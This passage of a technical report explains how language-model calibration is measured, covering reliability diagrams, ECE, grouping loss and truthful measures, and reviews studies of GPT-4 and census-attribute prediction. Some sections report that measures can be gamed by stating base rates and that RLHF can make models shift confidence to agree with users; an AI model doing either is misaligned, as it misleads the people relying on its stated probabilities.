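A change in ECE from 0.10 to about 0.11 matters when two models have similar ECEs, but much less when errors are large. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's ECE in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for every choice from 10 to 25 bins.

If a model states only a dozen different probabilities, it is simplest to skip the bins and plot one point for each probability. Each point should show its number of cases and an error bar. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether a point far from the diagonal represents 2,000 users or five. In many diagrams with equal-width bins, the middle points represent few cases because overconfident models rarely state probabilities near 50%.

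Some methods choose the number of bins automatically. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses one called ECESweep, which adds bins as long as the observed frequency keeps rising from each bin to the next. This assumes that predictions with higher stated probabilities come true more often.

### Diagrams without hand-picked bins

Dimitriadis and colleagues make the same assumption in a method they call CORP. They were responding to rain forecasts for Niamey whose reliability diagrams looked drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. CORP starts with the observed frequency for each distinct stated probability, in increasing order of probability. Wherever the frequency falls from one probability to the next, CORP merges the two and uses their joint frequency, repeating this until the frequencies never fall. The data determine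 the bins, so two researchers with the same data will draw the same diagram.

In the cancellation example, 80% of users with a stated probability of 60% wanted the fare, but only 70% of those with a stated probability of 90% did. CORP merges the two groups and assigns both a frequency of 75%. The diagram still shows an error because it plots this frequency against the original stated probabilities, placing one group 15 percentage points above the diagonal and the other 15 below. The true gaps are 20 points each, so CORP somewhat understates the error when a model's ranking is really reversed, because it treats the reversal as noise. That assumption may be wrong for a model's verbalised probabilities, so the unmerged frequencies are worth checking too.

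CORP also provides two kinds of uncertainty band. To draw a consistency band, the analyst assumes that every stated probability is correct, simulates new outcomes many times and redraws the diagram each time. If the real curve leaves the band that contains 90% of the simulated curves, noise is an unlikely explanation. A confidence band surrounds the estimated curve and shows how far it might be from the true one. Both bands assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Twenty questions about one user may violate this assumption, so they do not provide the same evidence as one question about each of twenty users.

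A tiny change in the forecasts can also change ECE drastically, a weakness that Błasiok and Nakkiran address. Suppose that half of the users always want the fare and half never do, and a model states 50% for everyone. The ECE is 0. If the model moves to 50.1% for those who want the fare and 49.9% for those who don't, the ECE calculated separately for each stated value jumps to 0.499, even though the forecasts have become slightly more useful.

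Their smooth ECE replaces bins with weighted averages. At each point on the scale, it averages the differences between outcomes and stated probabilities, giving most weight to cases with nearby stated probabilities. It then averages the absolute values of these results over the scale. The error it reports depends on the width of the neighbourhood that gets most of the weight. Their procedure sets this width equal to the resulting error, so nobody has to choose it and a badly calibrated model gets more smoothing. A small smooth ECE guarantees that small changes to the stated probabilities would make them calibrated. On one dataset in their paper, the ECE with 15 bins was 0.161 and the smooth ECE was 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016.

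*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different measure that is also called smooth ECE. It smooths the outcomes instead of the differences and has a fixed width of 0.01.

### Different users behind the same number

Even a carefully drawn reliability diagram can hide errors that cancel out between groups. Suppose a model gives every user in two equally large groups an 80% probability of wanting the fare. In one group 99% want it, and in the other 61% do. Overall 80% want it, so the point lies on the diagonal. With unlimited data, ECE, smooth ECE and the reliability part of the Brier score would all be zero, even though the model's probability is 19 points off the actual rate in each group.

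This error is the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, place it in a decomposition that refines the one given earlier for the best possible forecaster. With p for the stated probability, c for the frequency among all users who receive that number and p* for the best possible forecast,

E[(Y − p)²] = E[(p − c)²] + E[(c − p*)²] + E[(Y − p*)²]

The Brier score is the sum of the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the error that no forecaster could avoid. In the example, these are 0, 0.19² ≈ 0.036 and 0.124, which add up to 0.16. Recalibration cannot reduce the grouping loss, because it replaces each stated number with another and so still gives both groups the same number.

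Although p* is unknown, data can provide a lower bound on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use half the cases in a bin to find a split that separates high outcomes from low ones, for example between users with and without children. They then measure the frequency on each side of the split in the other half. If the frequencies differ by more than chance can explain, the model gave similar probabilities to groups with different outcome rates. The estimate also has to allow for the width of the bin, since users given 76% and 84% should have different outcome rates even if the model is perfect.

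They applied this to 15 image classifiers and to BART, a language model from 2019. Most classifiers showed substantial grouping loss on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as paintings and toys. After recalibration, one classifier's reliability curve lay on the diagonal, but the classifier was still strongly overconfident about some images and underconfident about others. They detected grouping loss in BART on question topics absent from its training, but not on familiar topics. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) later extended the approach to models that generate text.

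A lower bound can show that a model has a problem, but not that it has none. If the evaluators never recorded whether users had children, no split of their data will reveal a difference between parents and others. This is the reference class problem again, although the evaluators don't have to list the groups beforehand, as they would for multicalibration.

### When there are more than two possibilities

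Many hidden attributes have several possible values. A user's trip, for example, may be for business, a holiday or a family emergency. Most studies check only the probability of the model's most likely answer, which is known as top-label calibration. This check can miss large errors in the other probabilities. Suppose that for every user in some group a model assigns 50% to business, 40% to a holiday and 10% to an emergency, and the true shares are 50%, 10% and 40%. Its top answer is perfectly calibrated, but the probability it assigns to an emergency is only a quarter of the true share.

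Kumar, Liang and Ma give a medical example in which a system states a 50% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer. The patient's treatment may depend on the 10%, which top-label calibration does not cover.

Classwise calibration checks each possibility separately, with one reliability diagram for business trips, another for holidays and so on. Joint calibration is stricter, requiring that every possibility occur with its predicted frequency among all users who receive the same complete set of probabilities. This is rarely practical to check. Even if probabilities are given in steps of ten percentage points, there are 286 ways to divide 100% among four possibilities, so a test with 20 users for each would need 5,720 users, and its results would still be quite noisy. Separate diagrams for each possibility are a reasonable compromise if the rare possibilities have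 enough cases.

### Measures that a forecaster cannot game

In a finite sample, ECE can favour a forecaster who withholds information. Over random samples of 100 users from the flight example, the calendar forecaster, who states the best available probabilities, would have an average ECE of about 0.05, and the base-rate forecaster, who states 60% for everyone, about 0.04. Both are calibrated, but the calendar forecaster splits the users into two bins, and sampling noise in each bin adds to the ECE.

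*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which stating the true probabilities leads to a high ECE. The users' true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and only identical predictions share a bin. A forecaster who states each user's exact probability never repeats a number, so every bin contains one user, whose outcome is 0 or 1. The ECE is then at least one third, however many users there are. Stating 50% for everyone brings it close to zero. A forecaster who always states slightly more than 50% is miscalibrated but still has a lower ECE than the one who states the exact probabilities.

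The same weakness affects smooth calibration measures and, according to Hartline and colleagues, every calibration measure known before theirs. In any sample, replacing all the forecasts with their average reduces the error or leaves it unchanged. Developers who train or select language models on these measures might therefore end up with models that state the base rate for everyone.

A measure is truthful if no forecaster can expect a better score than by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score has this property, but it does not measure calibration alone, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster of uncertain events never gets it down to zero. Hartline and colleagues propose the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), which is truthful and does fall to zero for calibrated forecasts as the sample grows. Choose a boundary q at random between 0 and 1 and divide the n users into those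 with stated probabilities below q and those at or above it. Add up the differences between stated probability and outcome in each part, square the two sums, add them and divide by n². ATB is the average over all values of q:

ATB = average over q of [(Σ below q (p − Y))² + (Σ from q up (p − Y))²] / n²

ECE can be gamed because it divides by the size of each bin, so splitting users into more bins increases the total noise. ATB leaves out that division. When outcomes are independent, each user then contributes p*(1 − p*) to the expected total wherever the boundary falls, so a forecaster gains nothing by grouping users together. On random samples of 100 users, the average ATB is 0.0020 for the calendar forecaster, 0.0024 for the base-rate forecaster and about 0.026 for the exaggerated forecaster. This ranks the three correctly, though the scale is unfamiliar.

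*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to attributes with several values. In its experiments, changing the number of bins could reverse how models ranked on the usual calibration errors, which are based on the top answer. Rankings based on a truthful classwise error were more stable.

These results depend on independent outcomes that arrive after all the forecasts are in. Neither condition holds when an assistant learns about one user over several rounds. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) finds that, in that setting, a known measure that is approximately truthful for sequences of forecasts cannot also guarantee that people who act on the forecasts will lose little. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) also uses relaxed definitions, under which honest forecasts need only come close to the best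 achievable score. The calendar forecaster's advantage over the base-rate forecaster in ATB comes only from sampling variation and disappears as the sample grows, so testing for differences between users still requires the Brier score or a grouping-loss estimate.

### What counts as the truth about a preference

All of these measures require a known outcome. When a model predicts what a user wants, someone has to decide whether the outcome is the user's own report, a choice she makes, or a preference an experimenter assigned to a simulated user.

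Facts about real people usually come from self-reports. Cruz and colleagues, for example, scored models against people's answers to the American Community Survey, including whether their income exceeded $50,000. Their income test had 160,000 people, so each of ten equal-count bins would hold 16,000. At that size, the average gap due to chance is at most about 0.003, so sampling noise hardly matters, but a larger sample does not reduce errors in what people reported.

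Such errors can make a good model look overconfident. Suppose that 10% of users misreport whether they would want the fare, whatever their real preference. A model states 95% for a group in which 95% really would want it. The reports show

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

and the model appears to be 9 points too high. Against these reports, no stated probability above 90% could ever be calibrated. Recalibrating on them would make the model better at predicting what users report and worse at predicting what they want. One-sided errors have a different effect. If 15% of those who would want the cheap fare are reluctant to admit it, and nobody errs the other way, a true share of 60% appears as 51%.

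Asking the same users twice gives a rough estimate of how often their answers are wrong. If mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, an error rate of 10% means that 18% of users change their answer (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). But people who misjudge their own preferences may make the same mistake each time, so stable answers are only weak evidence that the answers are correct.

Simulated users avoid the problem of misreporting when a program calculates their choices from fixed weights. The experimenter then knows the right answer and can often calculate the best possible forecast, so even the grouping loss is measurable. However, the experimenter also invented the population and therefore its frequencies. For example, if the weight on price is equally likely to be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, two in five simulated users prefer to pay more. A model that expects most travellers to like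 low fares will look miscalibrated in this population, even though it may be right about real travellers.

When a language model plays the user, the outcomes also reflect the model's own habits. Puech and colleagues, for example, measured a tendency to favour the first answer in their simulated students. If the same model also forecasts the choices, the forecasts and the simulated choices may both rest on the same mistaken idea of how a business traveller behaves. They would then agree, and the reliability diagram would show no error.

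## Calibration of GPT-4 and later models over candidate answers

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, March 2023) contains two reliability diagrams that researchers still cite as evidence that post-training damages a language model's calibration. One is for the base model and the other is for the same model after post-training. Both use a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI took the token probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D for each question, sorted all of them into bins and plotted how often the options in each bin were correct. The ECE was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 for the post-trained one.

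GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 is an average over all four options, so it is compatible with an error of about 15 points in the preferred answer, which is the only one that most later studies check. Suppose a model overstates the probability of its preferred answer by 15 points on every question. Because the four probabilities sum to 100%, it understates the other three by 15 points in total, or 5 points each on average. The average gap is then (15 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 7.5 points, close to GPT-4's figure.

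Post-training seems to have changed the model's probabilities but not its ability to answer correctly. On the exams OpenAI tested, the base and post-trained models did equally well on multiple-choice questions on average.

The diagrams cover one set of questions and don't show how many cases each bin holds. They use token probabilities, so they provide no evidence about verbalised ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) also points out that the model was choosing among given options rather than generating its own answers. Calibration on other multiple-choice questions was sometimes good. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers to medical licensing questions were right 93% of the time when their average probability was 96%. GPT-3.5's answers with similar probabilities were right only 55% of the time.

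### Base models and the format of the question

OpenAI's result for the base model agreed with earlier work at Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. They labelled the answer options with letters, recorded the probability the model gave each letter, and calculated ECE with ten equal-count bins. The largest model was well calibrated, even on questions designed around common misconceptions. Calibration was better in larger models and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

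Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Even the largest model chose this option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help. An assistant that asks whether a trip is for business, a holiday or "something else" may also choose the third option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. The model looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. That adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a split of 97% to 3% becomes about 80% to 20%, without changing the order of the answers. Post-training had therefore mostly made this model's probabilities too extreme and left the information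 in them intact. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that a single temperature could not correct.

### Why post-training sharpens probabilities

The main explanation concerns what each kind of training rewards. A base model learns by minimising cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the one that the model prefers is right in 60% of cases that look the same to it. If it gives that answer a probability p, its average loss is

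−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

This is 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 0.673 at p = 0.6, where it is lowest, so training pulls the probability towards the true frequency. Now suppose that the model instead samples an answer and gets one point if it is right. Its average reward is

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

which keeps rising until p = 1. Always giving the likelier answer is the best policy, and the probability no longer carries any information about how often that answer is right. In practice, developers usually also penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which limits the effect.

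In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) develop the first half of this argument into a theory. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its cross-entropy loss. They then assume that training finds any such improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which is plausible but only partly proved.

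To test the theory, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics with models from several families. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

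Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained on example conversations with cross-entropy loss, and a version trained first in that way and then on preferences between pairs of answers. Only the version trained on preferences was significantly miscalibrated, so learning to follow instructions does not by itself explain the loss of calibration.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds other possible causes. Post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it, and RLHF can make them adjust their confidence to agree with the user. The paper also cites an argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that guessing is the better strategy on most benchmarks because "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero. This argument explains guessing better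 than it explains why models' probabilities are too high, since a model could guess and still state a probability of 30%.

Cross-entropy training can also make models worse at judging what they know. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it to teach new facts to seven open models, then asked each model whether it could answer various questions. All seven answered more questions correctly after training, but in six the probability of "yes" became worse at separating questions the model could answer from those it could not. In the worst case, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Training the models further on that judgement raised the AUC above its original level in all seven.

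### Asking GPT-4 for a number

If post-training distorts the probabilities of answers, a number that the model writes might be more reliable. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They used 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Because most of the models did not provide token probabilities, the researchers sampled ten answers and used the share of the most common one as a baseline. They compared this with verbalised probabilities, asking for either one guess or four guesses with a probability for each. The ECEs for GPT-4 were:

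| Questions | Share of ten samples | Verbalised, one guess | Verbalised, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Tian and colleagues say they square the gaps in their ECE, so these figures are best compared with each other, not with figures from other papers.

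On the science questions, asking the model to state its confidence as a number improved calibration only a little, but it helped more when the model also had to name alternative answers. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider other answers. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not improve the calibration of its stated confidence.

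The verbalised numbers were not always better calibrated than the samples. Claude 1's single-guess numbers had a higher ECE than its samples on two of the three sets. For GPT-4 on trivia, the verbalised numbers had a slightly worse Brier score than the samples (0.084 against 0.077) after the researchers fitted a temperature to each. So the samples could contain as much information even where the verbalised numbers were better calibrated before that fitting.

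### GPT-4 on questions about the future

A model's training data may contain the answers to trivia questions but should not contain the outcomes of future events. *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where users bet on questions they write themselves. All the questions had resolved after January 1, 2022, which dynomight took as the model's knowledge cutoff. dynomight prompted GPT-4 to act as an expert forecaster and state a probability for each question.

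GPT-4 was overconfident in both directions. Events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened about 60–75% of the time. Between these two points, the observed frequency rose about half as much as the stated probability.

GPT-4's true performance may have been worse, because dynomight could not rule out that its training data included some of the outcomes. OpenAI acknowledged that a small amount of that data came from after September 2021. On the other hand, some questions were almost impossible to forecast, such as one that read only "stonk".

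A smaller test had a similar result. Olli Järviniemi, commenting on the post, quotes a paper on a forecasting tournament held from July to October 2023. GPT-4's average Brier score on 23 questions was 0.20, against 0.07 for the median forecast of the human participants. GPT-4's forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% every time, which always scores 0.25.

Another commenter, Sune, explains why the theory about base models does not cover probabilities that a model writes out as numbers. If a model continues many stories about an event, each ending should appear as often as it does in similar texts. But cross-entropy training only makes the model write "70%" as often as people would, and those people may have been badly calibrated.

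### Models from 2025 and 2026

Newer models are still overconfident in several tests. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini answered 54% of 12,032 difficult exam questions correctly. A confidence score based on the consistency of its answers had an ECE of 0.29 but distinguished right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an AUC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on trivia.

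In 2026, Dai and Wang asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to state probabilities, and the high ones were also overconfident. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 families have since succeeded these models and may behave differently.

Hedging words are no easier to interpret. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied phrases such as "I think" in the answers of 13 models. For each phrase, they averaged how consistent a model's repeated answers were when it used the phrase, then used that average to predict the consistency of other answers with the same phrase. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 11 points within one set of questions and 26 points across different sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases were more stable, but they all corresponded to nearly the same level of consistency. The experiment compared the phrases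 with the models' consistency rather than their correctness, so it does not measure calibration in the usual sense.

Developers sometimes use the word "calibration" more broadly. *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's tests. The summary says the company treats calibration as part of honesty and expects the model to express appropriate uncertainty and not guess when its confidence is low. It also says the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. A model can improve in this sense by declining more questions it would get wrong, even if the answers it gives a 70% probability are still right only 50% of the time.

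### Better calibration or fewer errors

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, shows how accuracy affects these figures. Scale AI's leaderboard for the exam reports a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. This error is the root mean square of the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. According to besthub.dev's *Why Leading AI Models Flunk the New ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’ Benchmark*, GPT-4o had an error of 89%, and early reasoning models had errors above 70%.

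Accuracy on the exam has since risen a great deal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 53% even though it refused 9% of the questions. Higher accuracy can lower calibration error even if stated confidence does not change. A model that stated 100% for every answer would have a calibration error of 89% if it got 11% of the questions right, but 47% if it got 53% right.

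Most of the evidence suggests that higher accuracy narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by leaving less room for overconfidence. An overconfident model's average gap cannot exceed its error rate, and Nakkiran and colleagues found little relation between accuracy and calibration error apart from this limit. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further reinforcement learning made a small Qwen model more accurate, which narrowed the gap without fixing the underlying overconfidence. Supervised training on the same data gave an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034.

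Kadavath and colleagues' results are a partial exception, because calibration improved with model size in almost all of their tests. But the models were not noticeably better calibrated on the tasks where they were more accurate. A fairer comparison between an old model and a new one would give each a set of questions chosen so that both models have the same accuracy.

### Why these results do not transfer directly to hidden attributes

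A model can become more accurate on trivia by learning more facts, which makes its overconfidence less harmful. But for the flight user, the calendar limits accuracy to 72%, so the same overconfidence would remain just as harmful.

In most of these tests, the probabilities also describe the model's chance of being right. For a yes-or-no attribute, 67% confidence in "no" means a 33% probability of "yes". But if the trip could be for business, a holiday or an emergency, 50% confidence in "business" doesn't show how the remaining 50% is split between the other two.

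Judging one's own knowledge is a somewhat separate skill, and it transfers poorly even between kinds of factual question. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.86 on new trivia, but 0.61 when the task was to supply a missing word in a story, where they were also uniformly too low.

The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues is similarly limited because it predicts calibration only on data like the training text. Most travellers who write online about non-refundable fares may have lost money on one, so a model could match that text perfectly and still misjudge the users of a booking service.

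The Manifold questions that GPT-4 labelled "personal" are the closest these experiments come to testing predictions of a hidden attribute. One was whether the question's author would have taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate part of one's income, by July 1. The author presumably knew how seriously they were considering it, but GPT-4 had only the question. GPT-4 was well calibrated on sports, but dynomight calls its calibration on the personal questions horrendous. The curves for individual categories are noisy, though, because the 5,000 questions are spread over 16 categories.

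## Calibration over attributes of individual people

The most detailed test of language models' probabilities about individual people uses American census records. Cruz and colleagues built a software package, folktexts, that turns a record into a written description of a person. They used it to ask 17 models about something each description leaves out.

### From a census record to a probability

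The records come from the American Community Survey and cover about 3.2 million people. In the main task, the model receives ten facts about a person, including age, sex, race and place of birth, and predicts whether that person earned more than $50,000 in the past year. In four other tasks, it makes predictions about employment, public health insurance, a change of address and travel time to work. The respondents' own answers are treated as correct.

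Cruz and colleagues obtained two probabilities from each model. The first was the token probability of the lettered answers, averaged over both orders of the answers. For the second, they asked for the probability as a number, started the answer with "0." and took the most probable digits that followed. The 17 models had between 2 and 141 billion parameters. They included eight pairs, each with a base model and its post-trained version, and GPT-4o mini, which has no public base model.

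The language models received no solved examples. For comparison, the researchers trained two conventional statistical models on 1.5 million records: a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The income test covered 160,000 other people, 37% of whom earned more than $50,000.

### Good rankings and poor probabilities

The table shows some of the income results. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for lettered answers and the second for verbalised probabilities.

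| Model | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 74% / 78% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.82 | 68% / 74% |
| Mixtral 8x22B, post-trained | 0.21 / 0.11 | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.85 / 0.84 | 76% / 77% |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.20 / 0.24 | 0.86 / 0.82 | 70% / 54% |
| Llama 3 70B, post-trained | 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.86 / 0.84 | 69% / 67% |
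| Logistic regression | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 74% |
| XGBoost | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 82% |

All five language models in the table ranked people by income better than the logistic regression, which had learned from 1.5 million labelled records, but they gave much worse probabilities. Stating the base rate of 37% for everyone would give a Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.233. With lettered answers, the probabilities from GPT-4o mini and seven of the other 16 models, taken at face value, scored worse than that.

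Asking GPT-4o mini for a numerical probability instead of a lettered answer reduced its ECE from 0.24 to 0.05 and brought its Brier score close to XGBoost's. Numerical probabilities had a lower ECE than lettered answers in eight of the nine post-trained models, all except Yi 34B. AUC usually fell by a few points. Cruz and colleagues suggest this is because the models wrote only a few different numbers, so many people received the same score.

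Asking base models for a number had mixed results. The Llama 3 70B base model's verbalised probabilities had an AUC of 0.82 but an accuracy of only 54%, when answering "below $50,000" for everyone would have been right 63% of the time. Accuracy here treats any probability above 50% as a prediction that the person earned more than $50,000. Because accuracy was below 63%, more than half of the people given a probability above 50% must have earned less than that. A higher cut-off would have produced much more accurate predictions from the same ranking.

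### Probabilities near the extremes

With lettered answers, the base models' probabilities clustered too close to 50%, while the post-trained models' were often too close to 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B's confidence bias, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, went from −0.07 (underconfident) to 0.22 (overconfident) after post-training. Its accuracy stayed at about 70%, so its average confidence in its likelier answer must have risen from about 63% to 91%. Its AUC also stayed at 0.86, so post-training made the model far more confident without improving its predictions.

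ECE was higher after post-training in six of the eight pairs. The post-trained versions of Google's small Gemma models were the extreme case, giving nearly everyone a high probability of earning more than $50,000. Their ECEs were 0.61 and 0.63, about what a model would get by giving everyone a probability of 100%, since 63% of people earned less. Larger models ranked people better but were not reliably better calibrated.

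GPT-4's probabilities on exam questions also became less calibrated after post-training. On the census task, a model that is highly confident in almost every answer must be overconfident, because many people's incomes can't be predicted with confidence from ten facts about them.

### What happens when the model knows less

Cruz and colleagues also varied the number of facts in the description, starting Mixtral 8x7B with only a person's place of birth and race and adding two facts at a time until it had all ten. Birthplace and race are weak predictors of income, so a calibrated model's probabilities should be similar for nearly everyone at first and spread out as facts are added.

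Both versions of Mixtral were less confident when they had fewer facts, as they should be. However, the standard deviation of the base model's probabilities stayed between 0.02 and 0.06, while the post-trained model's ranged from 0.16 to 0.41.

XGBoost's results give an idea of the right amount of spread. For a calibrated forecaster, resolution equals the variance of the probabilities, so the decomposition of the Brier score gives

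variance = uncertainty − Brier score = 0.233 − 0.13 ≈ 0.10

This is a standard deviation of about 0.32 with all ten facts. The base model's probabilities were therefore at least five times too close together. They were informative (the AUC was 0.83) but differed by only a few percentage points. An assistant that acts only above a fixed probability, such as 80%, would almost never act if it used them.

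### One model, several attributes

GPT-4o mini was well calibrated on income but not on other attributes. The next table gives the ECE of verbalised probabilities from three post-trained models, with the AUC in brackets.

| Model | Income | Employment | Change of address |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.05 (0.83) | 0.23 (0.80) | 0.22 (0.49) |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.25 (0.84) | 0.05 (0.88) | 0.05 (0.52) |
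| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.11 (0.84) | 0.06 (0.87) | 0.05 (0.54) |

GPT-4o mini was the best calibrated of the three models on income and the worst on the other two attributes. At least one model was well calibrated on each of the five tasks, but it was not always the same one, and identifying it required labelled data. Cruz and colleagues conclude that users of such probabilities will probably always need some labelled cases, which weakens the main attraction of asking a language model.

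When predicting changes of address, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 but ranked people barely better than chance. Similarly, a forecaster who gave everyone the base rate would be well calibrated but unable to distinguish between people.

### Different errors for different racial groups

Cruz and colleagues also drew separate reliability diagrams for White, Black and Asian people, the three largest racial categories in the data. The two worst models, the post-trained versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, gave Black people lower probabilities of a high income than Asian people with the same true chance of one. The average difference was 0.17 for Mixtral and 0.13 for Yi.

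Suppose that a Black applicant and an Asian applicant each have a 60% chance of earning more than $50,000. A model with a gap of 0.17 might assign 48% to the first and 65% to the second. If a service makes an offer only to people whose estimate is above 50%, only the Asian applicant would get it, although both are equally likely to earn that much.

The other models had no gaps this striking, and some base models showed the reverse, overestimating Black people's incomes relative to other groups. The bias therefore varies by model and has to be checked in each one. The comparison also covers only race and income. An assistant's users differ in many other ways, and testing those differences in the same way would require enough users with known answers in every group.

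### Repeats on other data and newer models

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used folktexts on 31 datasets, including social surveys, medical records and bank marketing data. They sampled up to 1,000 rows from each and read the token probabilities of lettered answers. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, with median AUCs of 0.72 and 0.71. Poor calibration therefore extends beyond census questions, though some of the datasets concern cars or flight delays instead of people.

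In many datasets, a model's probabilities were consistently too low or consistently too high, a different pattern from the one Cruz and colleagues found. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identified the features that mattered but misjudged how common the outcome was. For example, an assistant might correctly rank its users by their interest in refundable fares but estimate that twice as many want one as do.

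Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns of the same datasets, for 316 tasks in all. For GPT-4o mini, the dataset explained only 19% of the variation in AUC across tasks, so a model's success in guessing customers' ages is weak evidence that it can guess their savings. Some of this variation arises because some attributes are harder to predict than others. When the researchers divided each AUC by that of a trained XGBoost model, the dataset explained 53% of the variation.

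The best warning sign that required no labelled data was a model giving nearly everyone the same probability, which usually meant it ranked people badly. GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.84 on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 across all tasks. But the spread of a model's probabilities predicts how well it ranks people, not how well calibrated it is, and post-trained models can produce widely spread probabilities without good reason.

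All four models in this study date from 2023 or 2024. The method requires token probabilities, which most of the newest commercial models don't return. The evidence on newer models comes from smaller tests of other attributes.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested how well GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, could estimate the probability that individual learners would complete the next step of a problem correctly. Its probabilities were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 points when the prompt included more context. They were almost unrelated to the outcomes, with correlations of 0.03 and 0.10. When the researchers repeated the questions, the new answers correlated with the old ones at about 0.77, so the estimates were fairly stable even though they were inaccurate.

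### Calibrated probabilities and biased group estimates

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o's token probabilities predict voters' race from their names. In Florida, where voter records include self-reported race, the probabilities were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.16. BISG, a standard method that combines surnames with census data about neighbourhoods, had an ECE of 0.10. A simple classifier trained on names that a language model had labelled had an ECE of 0.03.

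The study then used the classifier's probabilities to estimate differences between racial groups, along with intervals meant to contain the true values. The intervals contained the true value for only five of the twelve gaps in turnout and income, and for none of the six gaps in party registration.

A likely reason is that the probabilities were calibrated over all voters but not within each party. Suppose half of the voters with a certain name are Black, but the share is 70% among Democrats and 30% among the rest. A stated probability of 50% is then calibrated overall, but anyone who uses it to estimate how many of the Democrats are Black will get too low a figure and will underestimate the difference between the groups. An assistant can make the same mistake if it predicts an attribute from one part of a user's record and then uses that prediction in a decision that depends on another part.

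### Guesses from a person's own writing

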